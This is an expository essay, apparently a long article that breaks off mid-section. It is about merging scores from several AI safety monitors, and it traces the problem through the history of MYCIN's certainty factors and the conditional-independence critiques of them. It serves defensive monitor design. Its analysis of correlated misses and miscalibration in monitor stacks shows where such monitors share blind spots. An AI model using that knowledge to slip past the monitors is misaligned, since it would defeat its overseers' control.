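# Combining Scores from Several AI Safety Monitors: Certainty Factors, Correlated Errors and Calibration

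## Monitor scores, thresholds and Bayes' rule

Companies that offer large language models to the public check them with automatic monitors. A monitor reads a user's request, the model's answer, an action the model proposes or the model's internal activations, and returns a score or a verdict on harm. Developers often run several monitors on the same case and use a rule to combine their scores into one decision. The monitors and the rule together make up a stack. Designers of medical expert systems faced the same problem of merging uncertain evidence in the 1970s.

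Suppose a user asks an assistant how two pesticides break down in soil, and the assistant starts to answer. A probe, which reads the assistant's activations, scores the exchange 0.30. A guard model, a language model trained to spot harmful content, scores it 0.85. A judge, a general language model following written instructions, rates it 7 out of 10, which the system rescales to 0.70. The operator has set the system to block anything that scores 0.80 or above. If the system averages the three scores, it gets 0.62 and sends the answer. It blocks the answer if it uses the maximum, which is 0.85.

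Real systems merge scores this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. What justifies merging these scores, and what does the merged score mean?

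### What each score measures

A probe can be as simple as a logistic regression. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train theirs on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. A sigmoid function maps the probe's raw output to a number between 0 and 1.

A guard model such as Llama Guard begins its output with either "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from the probability that the model assigns to that first word, so a score of 0.85 means the model has an 85% chance of writing "unsafe". This probability may differ from the share of exchanges with that score that are actually harmful, which can only be measured with labelled data.

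Judges vary more in what they output. The prompted Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues use return only a verdict, so there is no threshold to adjust. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) gets a continuous score from its judges by reading the probabilities at the point where the judge writes its verdict. Other judges give a rating out of ten, with no defined difference in harm between a 6 and a 7. The scores of 0.30, 0.85 and 0.70 in the pesticide case share a range but have little else in common.

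### Thresholds and error rates

The threshold is the score above which the system acts. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor lets through (recall is one minus the miss rate), and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Each rate is conditional on whether the case is actually harmful. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes the miss rate as P(f = 0 | y = 1), the probability that the judge passes an input given that it is malicious. Its "benign pass rate", P(f = 0 | y = 0), is one minus the false-alarm rate.

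Neither rate depends on how common harm is, but both depend on which cases the evaluator counts. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14% of harmless security questions that look like attacks. A single false-alarm rate for this monitor would mean almost nothing without the mix of traffic it was measured on. When the same researchers chose thresholds for their probes, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, because attacks are rare.

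### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

With one monitor and one threshold, a score only has to rank harmful cases above harmless ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. If an engineer squares every score, the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUROC. If the engineer also squares the threshold, the system flags the same cases as before.

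Stating a probability is a harder job. A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive 0.85, about 85% turn out to be harmful. To measure this, researchers usually sort cases into bins by score and average the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, which gives the expected calibration error. (Cunningham and colleagues also write that they "calibrated" their classifiers, but they mean that they chose thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. That is threshold setting.)

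A model can rank cases well and still produce poorly calibrated probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) evaluates models that estimate whether a security guardrail's verdict is right. On datasets held out from training, their AUROC stayed high, but the best of them had a calibration error of 0.206, a gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, the best-calibrated model.

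This becomes a problem only when an operator combines scores from several monitors. Suppose someone squares only the guard model's scores in the pesticide case. The guard model ranks cases exactly as before, but its 0.85 becomes 0.72, and under the maximum rule the system now releases an answer that it used to block. Moving the stack's threshold does not generally fix this, because squaring the scores has changed which monitor scores highest on some cases. Averages and maxima make sense only if the scores share a common scale, and probability is the obvious candidate.

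### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds restate a probability p as p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. Bayes' rule, in the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

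The word "likelihood" is confusing here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the terminology unfortunate. The likelihood is the probability of an alarm given harm, but the operator wants the probability of harm given an alarm.

Suppose the base rate of harmful exchanges is one in 10,000, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.90/0.01 = 90. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 90 to 9,999, so the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful is about 0.9%. Counts give the same result. In a million exchanges, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 90 of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

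The alarm is still strong evidence because it raises the odds of harm ninetyfold, but those odds started very low. Silence is also informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, which lowers the probability of harm to roughly 1 in 100,000.

Published figures show how much the result depends on the base rate. *StepShield* (2026) tested a judge that looks for rogue behaviour by AI agents. The judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the others. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The third row below shows the StepShield judge at the base rate of the worked example.

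| Monitor | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Base rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Judge in *StepShield* | 17 | 8.1% | 60% |
| The same judge | 17 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% |
| Essay detector in *Who Wrote This?* | 19 | 1% | 16% |
| The same detector | 19 | 50% | 95% |

An alarm can be weak evidence even when the detector has high recall. Another detector in the StepShield tests caught 86% of rogue cases but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1.1, so an alarm raises the odds that a case is rogue by only about 10%.

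Two refinements matter when merging scores. First, the ratio of 90 covers all scores above the threshold together, but each particular score has its own likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful cases that receive that score divided by the share of harmless cases that do. Second, calibration holds only for a given base rate. If the guard model in the pesticide case is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are harmful, its score of 0.85 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.06%.

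### Adding evidence from several monitors

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, or logit, and on that scale the worked example becomes −9.2 + 4.5 = −4.7. Cunningham and colleagues take their weighted sum on this scale. It is appealing for anyone with several monitors because they can start from the log-odds of the base rate and add the log of each monitor's likelihood ratio.

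That sum is correct only under conditional independence. Two monitors are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a case is harmful, one monitor's score gives no further information about the other's. Among harmful cases, a miss by one monitor must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless cases. Two good monitors that meet this condition will still agree most of the time, because both respond to harm.

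How much a second alarm raises the probability of harm depends on whether the two monitors are conditionally independent. Suppose the monitor in the worked example has a partner with the same error rates, and both raise an alarm. If the two are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 8,100 and the probability of harm rises from 0.9% to about 45%. If the partner is a copy of the first monitor, its alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 0.9%. The operator sees the same alarms in both cases, and each monitor's error rates are also the same. Real pairs can fall well short of independence. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports two judges that each missed 10.5% of the agent actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, where independence predicts 1.1%.

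### Coherence

An uncertainty calculus is a rule or set of rules for combining degrees of belief. Bayes' rule is part of one such calculus. Averaging three monitor scores is another if someone reads the average as a degree of belief in harm.

Degrees of belief are coherent if they agree with some joint probability distribution. *How to assess coherent beliefs* (Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2021) defines them as coherent if some probability measure extends the stated numbers. A calculus is coherent if some joint distribution agrees with both its inputs and its output.

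The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple example of degrees of belief that break the rules of probability. A person believes a claim to degree 0.75 and its negation to degree 0.30. That person would consider $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so buying both means spending $105 to receive $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021) restates the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's general theorem that betting prices are safe from a sure loss exactly when they extend to a probability.

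Coherence is a weak requirement, though. Wise and Henrion point out in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (written in 1985, dated 2013 online) that a joint distribution over m true-or-false propositions takes 2^m − 1 independent numbers to specify. With three monitors that each flag or pass a case, and a fourth proposition for whether the case is harmful, that is 15 numbers. An operator who knows the base rate and both error rates of each monitor has seven of them. With ten monitors, the operator has 21 out of 2,047. Any rule that produces a probability from so few numbers depends on assumptions about the rest, whether or not its designer considered them.

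Wise and Henrion give formulas for the main assumptions about how events overlap. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses overlap as much as possible, both miss the same 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of harmful cases, and if the misses overlap as little as possible, they never both miss the same case. All three results are consistent with the 10% miss rates, so only a record of both monitors on the same harmful cases can show which is closest to the truth.

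The precedent for combining monitor scores is MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose infections. Its creators combined evidence using numbers called certainty factors, and justified the method by showing that the program performed as well as human experts. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), a paper from 1985, showed that giving these numbers a probabilistic meaning requires the evidence to be conditionally independent, both given the hypothesis and given its negation. MYCIN's creators had left this assumption implicit.

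## How MYCIN combined certainty factors

MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, built it with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. They first planned a program that would read doctors' prescriptions and warn of bad ones. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the project members' 1984 book, explains that they changed the plan because such a program would have to be an expert on antibiotics, and with minor changes it could advise doctors directly.

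Doctors had reason to want advice on prescribing antibiotics. The chapter cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 340 hospital patients on antibiotics, in which a panel of experts judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Part of the difficulty was that a laboratory usually needed at least one or two days to identify an organism from a culture. A very sick patient could not wait that long, so the doctor had to choose a drug from partial clues such as the organism's shape and how it took up a stain.

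MYCIN stored knowledge about these clues as if–then rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism from a list of 120 possibilities, it gathered every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions, either by using further rules or by asking the doctor. The group planned to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the medical rules in 1978.

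The rules needed numbers because the physicians who supplied the rules were rarely certain. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports that Cohen and Axline used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". Several such rules often gave evidence about the same organism, so the program also needed a way to combine their numbers.

### Why the builders gave up on probability

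The group first planned to put a probability on each rule and combine the probabilities with Bayes' rule. In a 1975 paper, *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, Shortliffe and Buchanan explained why they dropped this plan.

MYCIN used certainty factors instead of Bayes' rule partly because Bayes' rule required too many probabilities. Without simplifying assumptions, it requires the probability of every combination of findings under every hypothesis. Ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 1,024 combinations, so a program with 120 organisms would need more than 120,000 probabilities for those ten findings. The book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, says the group could not acquire all the numbers a Bayesian calculation required. The usual shortcut, nicknamed "idiot Bayes", was to assume that the findings are conditionally independent given each disease. Heckerman's *The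 Certainty-Factor Model* says that this assumption was often inaccurate in practice and that Shortliffe and Buchanan designed certainty factors to avoid it.

The other reason was that the experts did not treat a rule's strength as a probability. One MYCIN rule concluded, with a strength of 0.7, that an organism was streptococcus if it was round, grew in chains and stained gram-positive. If 0.7 were a probability, the same findings would imply a 0.3 probability that the organism was something else. The experts accepted the 0.7 but rejected the 0.3, because they saw the findings as evidence for streptococcus and not as evidence against it.

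This is a weak objection to probability. If the findings raise the probability of streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.7, the probability of some other organism falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The remaining 0.3 comes from the earlier belief and not from the findings, just as the experts insisted. They were thinking about how much the findings changed their belief, while a probability measures the resulting belief. Shortliffe and Buchanan used the change in belief as their basic quantity.

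### Belief, disbelief and the certainty factor

Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) for its probability afterwards. The 1975 paper defines a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD):

MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if the evidence raises the probability of h, and 0 otherwise

MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h) if the evidence lowers the probability of h, and 0 otherwise

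CF = MB − MD

MB is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and MD is the share of the existing belief that it removes. A single piece of evidence cannot do both, so one of the two is always zero. The certainty factor runs from −1 (disproved) through 0 (no change) to 1 (proved).

In the streptococcus example, MB is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. For the hypothesis that the organism is something else, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which gives an MD of 0.67 and a CF of −0.67. The two certainty factors add up to zero rather than one, so an expert who supports a conclusion never has to assign a positive number to its negation.

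The CF depends heavily on the starting probability. If evidence raises a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.7, the CF is about 0.70, almost the same as the final probability. If the hypothesis starts at 0.5 instead, the CF is only 0.4. MYCIN's builders defended leaving out starting probabilities because the system considered many organisms, each unlikely at the outset. But *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that MYCIN used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an organism was significant, where one of the two answers must start at 0.5 or more.

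In practice, the experts seldom calculated a CF from the definition. The group asked them how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew the premises, and they named a number. A few rules rested on published statistics, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, but most combined probability with the harm of being wrong. For example, the rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that organism is often fatal and resists most common drugs. A CF of 0.2 could also mean either that the expert was sure of a small effect or that the expert was unsure whether there was any effect. By 1984 the builders thought it better to read CFs as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion. This reading is far from the definition, and it means that the same CF could measure different things in two rules, much like the probe's score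 and the judge's rating in the pesticide case.

### The combining rules

Heckerman illustrates the arithmetic with a story about a burglar alarm. Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Dr. Watson, a practical joker, who says that the alarm at Holmes's house is ringing. A second neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, drinks a little but is far more reliable. Three rules describe the situation:

- If Watson calls, then the alarm is ringing (0.5).
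- If Gibbons calls, then the alarm is ringing (0.9).
- If the alarm is ringing, then there is a burglary (0.99).

Suppose both neighbours call. Their two rules support the same conclusion, so the model merges them by parallel combination. For two positive certainty factors x and y, the result is

x + y − xy

which here gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Each new rule closes a share of the gap that the earlier ones left. Watson's call brings belief in the alarm halfway to 1, and Gibbons's call then closes 0.9 of the remaining half. The order makes no difference, and the result is always at least as high as the stronger of the two. (An average would give 0.70 and a maximum 0.90.) Two negative certainty factors combine in the same way with the signs reversed.

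The next step is to infer the burglary from the alarm. When the conclusion of one rule is the premise of another, the model uses serial combination, which multiplies the CF of the premise by the CF of the second rule, here 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94. If the CF of the premise is zero or negative, the second rule contributes nothing.

Many rules have several conditions, so the model combines the conditions' certainty factors into one for the whole premise. It takes the minimum if the conditions are joined by "and" and the maximum if they are joined by "or". Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the example of a rule with a strength of 0.8 that assigns an organism to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. In this example, the three conditions have certainty factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the premise gets 0.6 and the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8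 = 0.48.

The maximum and the parallel rule can give different results for the same evidence. Suppose any one of three findings points to a disease with a strength of 0.5, and a patient definitely has all three. If the expert writes one rule with an "or" in its premise, the conclusion gets 0.5. If the expert writes three separate rules, it gets 0.875. MYCIN did not accept a bare "or" between the main conditions of a rule, so experts usually wrote separate rules. The builders knew that the total might then differ greatly from the number the expert would have put on the single rule. They wrote that they left the problem alone because a clear need to fix it never arose.

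### The cutoff at 0.2

MYCIN also used a threshold that these formulas omit. It counted a condition as true only if its certainty factor was above 0.2. Otherwise the condition failed and the rule did not apply. If the organism in the last example had been aerobic with a CF of 0.21, the rule would have contributed 0.17 to its conclusion, and with a CF of 0.20 it would have contributed nothing.

The main purpose of the 0.2 cutoff was to save questions. MYCIN worked backwards, so without the cutoff a barely supported first condition would have led it to check the second and third, and each check could mean more questions for a busy doctor. Under the minimum rule, a premise with one condition at 0.2 could not score higher than 0.2, so the answers would have made little difference. The cutoff also kept MYCIN from recommending treatment for nearly everything, since a very sick patient shows a little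 evidence of almost every disease. Shortliffe describes the value as "selected empirically", and *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it arbitrary.

Because of this shortcut, anyone who assigned small certainty factors also set, intentionally or not, how many weak rules it took for a conclusion to count. MYCIN compared the cutoff with the accumulated total for a conclusion, so weak rules could pass it together. Two rules of 0.1 give 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the program ignores the conclusion. A third brings the total to 0.19 + 0.1 − 0.019 = 0.271, and the conclusion counts. If each rule is 0.05, it takes five.

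### The emails of February 1976

Victor Yu took the combining formula into account when he wrote MYCIN's rules for meningitis, many of which drew on soft clinical signs rather than laboratory results. He gave the rules certainty factors in steps of 0.05, starting at 0.05, and adjusted the numbers until they behaved sensibly with the formula and the cutoff. After that he kept the scale fixed, and when the program went wrong he looked for missing medical information. Carli Scott, the project's first full-time employee, summed up a meeting about this in an email of February 26, 1976. The replies, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* prints in full, show the group arguing over what its numbers meant.

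Bill Clancey, a student on the project, objected most strongly. He had found that the numbers hardly mattered above 0.2, since changing them by as much as 0.2 did not affect which rules succeeded. An experiment in 1979 tested this more systematically. Below 0.2, small changes decided whether a conclusion counted at all, and nobody had a firm sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. He also could not see how a finding could be evidence if, taken alone, it left the conclusion officially unknown. And he worried about combinations that no doctor had considered. Six weak rules might fire together for a patient whose combination of findings made no medical sense. A doctor would ask, for instance, why someone had prescribed this patient steroids, but the formula would add up the six numbers regardless. Clancey suspected that Yu's rules were fragments of larger rules that someone should write out in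 full.

Yu replied that he had separated the premises because he believed they were independent, and that this covered subtle clinical situations the program would otherwise miss. Shortliffe supported him. Clinicians do collect many small signs and then decide whether the total justifies treatment, and a cutoff is a reasonable model of that decision. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a rule without upsetting Yu's system. Yu thought that his reference points would make adding rules easier, and that the older rules for blood infections were more fragile because they had no such guidelines.

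I think Clancey was right about the danger but wrong about where it lay, and within a few days he came to much the same view.

 By March 1 he accepted that the problem concerned all of MYCIN's rules, whatever their size, and on March 3 he circulated a memo with an example about whether to carry an umbrella:

- If the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, then expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, then expect rain (−0.9).
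- If there are many clouds, then expect rain (0.1).

Each number seemed right to Clancey on its own. When all three conditions hold, the two positive rules give a belief of 0.19 and the disbelief is 0.9, so the CF is −0.71 and rain looks very unlikely. Clancey's own judgement for a cloudy summer day with some rain in the forecast was 0.5 in favour of rain. Clouds and a 20% forecast are strong evidence of rain in a dry summer, when they are unusual, but weak evidence in winter, when they are common. No fixed number for clouds can reflect both situations. Clancey wrote that in such cases "a FUNCTION is replacing a logical argument".

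His remedy was to write a rule for each combination that matters. But three conditions can form seven combinations, and each further condition roughly doubles the count, so this approach can require as many numbers as had discouraged the builders from using probability. Separate rules are safe only if nothing significant follows from their conditions occurring together. The memo gives conditional independence as the matching requirement in probability theory. Shortliffe had already explained this in an internal memo in January 1976, and Clancey admitted that the ideas "have long been known and were simply overlooked or undervalued by me". Shortliffe's memo also compared five alternative models and favoured one that used prior probabilities. The group never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already performing well.

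### Runaway totals and single vetoes

The builders also found two faults in the arithmetic. Mitch Model, who was considering certainty factors for another program, noticed how quickly the total approaches 1 under the parallel rule. The table shows the total when several rules with the same CF support one conclusion.

| CF of each rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
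| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

The total can only rise as supporting rules accumulate. With enough of them, every hypothesis ends up near 0.99, and the scores no longer separate strong candidates from weak ones. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes this convergence as rapid however small the individual numbers are, which overstates its speed for the weakest rules. MYCIN mostly avoided this problem because a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the parallel formula mattered only for a few key questions. The builders considered damping the formula for other uses but never did.

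The second fault did cause wrong answers. MYCIN originally kept separate running totals of belief and disbelief for each hypothesis, and subtracted disbelief from belief at the end. Suppose eight or nine rules with certainty factors between 0.4 and 0.8 support an organism, which brings belief to about 0.999, and then one contrary rule of −0.8 succeeds. The result is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just under the cutoff, so MYCIN treats the organism as unsupported. More supporting rules could not have changed this, because belief cannot exceed 1 and the difference therefore could not rise above 0.2.

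Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula for certainty factors of opposite sign to

(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

The same case now gives 0.199/0.2 = 0.995 (the chapter prints 0.99), so one contrary rule barely reduces strong support. When the two sides are nearly equal, the result stays small, as when 0.55 and −0.5 combine to give 0.1.

The new formula also let MYCIN store one number per hypothesis instead of two. Under the old method, a single running total would have depended on the order in which the rules fired. For example, if two rules of 0.5 fire before one of −0.5, they combine to 0.75, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.25. If the negative rule fires second, it cancels the first, and the last rule brings the total to 0.5. Van Melle's formula gives 0.5 in either order. From about 1977, the group used the formula in all the systems it built with EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN's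 rule machinery for other fields.

Van Melle did not change the formula for evidence of the same sign, so weak rules still pushed the combined certainty factor towards 1. His change also did not help with rules that interact. In Clancey's umbrella example, the revised formula gives −0.88 instead of −0.71, which is even further from the 0.5 that Clancey thought correct.

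## The independence assumptions hidden in certainty factors

MYCIN's builders chose the formula x + y − xy because it gave sensible results, and they presented certainty factors as an alternative to probability. In 1976, J. Barclay Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the formula follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent. Anyone who used the formula was therefore assuming independence, which limits the numbers an expert can consistently supply.

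### Deriving the formula from probability

The measure of belief (MB) is the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes, so 1 − MB is the share it leaves. By Bayes' rule, this equals P(e|not h)/P(e), which compares how common the finding is among patients without the disease with how common it is among all patients. If two findings are independent in both of these groups, their ratios multiply:

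1 − MB(both) = (1 − MB₁)(1 − MB₂)

Multiplying this out gives MB₁ + MB₂ − MB₁MB₂, which is MYCIN's formula. The formula for disbelief follows in the same way if the findings are independent among all patients and among those with the disease.

Adams then gave an example in which the MB values contradict the independence assumption. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1/11, and a finding with an MB of 0.7 raises it to 8/11, an eightfold increase. If a second finding is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, the two increases multiply. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the second finding alone can raise the probability by a factor of at most 11/8, from 1/11 to 1/8. That corresponds to an MB of 0.0375 (Adams prints 0.035). An expert who gives the second finding an MB of 0.3 has therefore contradicted the assumption, and the program would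 not reveal the contradiction. If the first finding proves the disease, no independent finding can have any diagnostic value.

With MBs of 0.7 and 0.0375, assuming independence among patients who have the disease gives a final probability of 1. MYCIN's formula, which requires independence among patients who do not have it, gives 0.74. Two findings can be independent among everyone, among the sick and among the healthy only if at least one finding is unrelated to the disease. Findings that are both more common in sick people tend to occur together in a population that mixes sick and healthy people. Adams noted that most researchers avoid this problem by assuming independence only within separate groups.

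Adams also showed that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The evidence removes half of the doubt about the first, giving it a CF of 0.5, and three quarters of the doubt about the second, giving it a CF of 0.75. A program that picks the highest CF would therefore pick the less probable hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is a better measure of change, but it gives the same wrong order, with 2.25 for the first hypothesis and 16 for the second. Both measures rank hypotheses by how much the evidence changed their probability, rather than by how probable they now are.

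The rules for "and" and "or" also depend on unstated assumptions. If two hypotheses can't both be true and each has an MB of 0.4, the minimum rule still assigns 0.4 to the claim that both are true. The maximum rule assigns 0.4 to the claim that at least one is true, even though the evidence supports that claim more strongly than it supports either hypothesis alone.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

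Adams worked from the MYCIN builders' definition of a certainty factor, which Heckerman showed conflicts with the system's arithmetic. Under that definition, if a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, a CF of 0.7 raises it to 0.82, and a CF of −0.5 then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability halves to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's revised formulas give the same result in either order, so they cannot be combining certainty factors as defined.

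Heckerman kept the formulas and looked for a definition that fits them. He took as axioms the properties that the builders wanted, such as that order should not matter and that a CF of zero should change nothing. Any probabilistic quantity that satisfies these axioms, he proved, must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio L. One such function reproduces MYCIN's formulas exactly:

CF = (L − 1)/L if L is at least 1

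CF = L − 1 if L is below 1

The first line is equivalent to 1 − CF = 1/L. MYCIN's formula for two positive certainty factors multiplies their values of 1 − CF, so it also multiplies their likelihood ratios. In the burglar alarm story, Watson's call has a CF of 0.5, so its likelihood ratio is 2, and Gibbons's call has a CF of 0.9, so its ratio is 10. The product is 20, which gives a combined CF of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, the same as before.

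Van Melle's formula for opposite signs began as a practical fix, but it also agrees with Bayes' rule. In the earlier case of 0.999 and −0.8, the ratios are 1,000 and 0.2. Their product is 200, which corresponds to the formula's 0.995. The old subtraction gave a result equivalent to a ratio of only about 1.25.

The arithmetic is sound if each likelihood ratio stays the same whatever else is known. This is a strong requirement, because it means that any relevant finding must be conditionally independent of the other evidence, both given the hypothesis and given its negation. Suppose that, given some other evidence, a finding occurs in a share a of patients with the disease and a share b of patients without it. The likelihood ratio of the finding is a/b, and the likelihood ratio of its absence is (1 − a)/(1 − b). If the other evidence changes neither ratio, it cannot change a or b, because the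 two ratios together determine both shares. The exception is an irrelevant finding, for which both ratios are 1 and a and b can change together.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, illustrates the requirement with two urns. The first contains two black balls and one white ball, and the second contains one black and two white. Someone draws balls from one urn without knowing which it is. If each ball is put back after the draw, a black ball always has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the first urn, which is a CF of 0.5. If the balls stay out, a second black ball after a first black one proves that the urn is the first, so its CF is 1. After a white ball, a black ball has a CF of only 0.5, so no fixed CF for a black ball is right in both cases.

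### Why more than two hypotheses cause trouble

MYCIN chose among 120 organisms, and independence given the negation of a hypothesis is much harder to satisfy when the negation covers many possibilities. Heckerman and Horvitz show this with three equally likely urns. The first contains equal numbers of black and white balls, the second only white balls and the third only black balls. This time each ball is put back after it is drawn, so the draws are independent given any particular urn.

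The draws are not independent given "not the first urn". A black ball has a probability of one half whether the urn is the first or one of the other two, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its CF is 0. But if an earlier ball was white, the urn cannot be the third, which holds only black balls. A black ball then rules out the second, which holds only white balls, so it proves that the urn is the first and its CF is 1.

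Suppose there are more than two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and given each hypothesis's negation. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proved that at most one piece of evidence can then change the probability of any given hypothesis. Earlier researchers had claimed that no updating was possible, but the philosopher Clark Glymour found a counterexample. Johnson's result is a weaker version of their claim that does hold.

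The proof is short. For each of the n hypotheses, Johnson combined the two independence assumptions into one equation. Adding up the n equations gives

(n − 2) × P(E₁ and E₂) = (n − 2) × P(E₁) × P(E₂)

With two hypotheses, both sides of the equation are zero, so it adds no constraint. With three or more, it implies that the two findings are independent in the whole population. As in Adams's case, if two findings are independent in the whole population, and also independent given the hypothesis and given its negation, then at most one of them can be evidence for or against the hypothesis.

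Johnson's example of two measuring instruments shows why the assumption fails in ordinary situations. Suppose two thermometers have unrelated errors. If we know a patient's temperature is exactly 39°C, one reading gives no further information about the other. But if we know only that the temperature is not 39°C, a reading of 41°C on one thermometer makes a similar reading on the other much more likely.

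The "idiot Bayes" method that MYCIN's builders rejected assumes only that pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. Certainty factors also assume independence given each hypothesis's negation, so they rest on a stronger assumption than the method they were meant to improve on. Heckerman does credit them with one advantage, which is that they can represent an intermediate event. The calls from Watson and Gibbons are not independent given a burglary, because both neighbours respond to the alarm. Certainty factors can place the alarm between the calls and the burglary, whereas idiot Bayes links the calls directly to the burglary.

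Safety monitors usually classify cases as either harmful or harmless, so Johnson's theorem does not rule out conditional independence for them. But each category contains several kinds of case. The Gemini monitor that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14% of harmless security questions. Suppose these security questions make up 5% of harmless traffic and ordinary coding prompts make up the rest, and two monitors with these error rates err independently within each kind. Each monitor flags about 1% of all harmless traffic. If their errors were independent across all harmless traffic, both would flag the same case about once in 10,000 harmless cases, but in this example they do so about once in 1,000.

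### Detachment and locality

Rule-based programs were popular partly because engineers could add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. Heckerman and Horvitz call this syntactic modularity and distinguish it from semantic modularity, which means that each rule remains correct when other rules are added or deleted. Logical rules have both properties. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, whatever else is true of them. Uncertain rules usually have only syntactic modularity, so adding or deleting one can make the program's numbers wrong even though the program still runs.

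The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided modularity into two principles. Under detachment, a rule applies once its premise is established, regardless of how it was established. Under locality, the rule applies regardless of what else is known.

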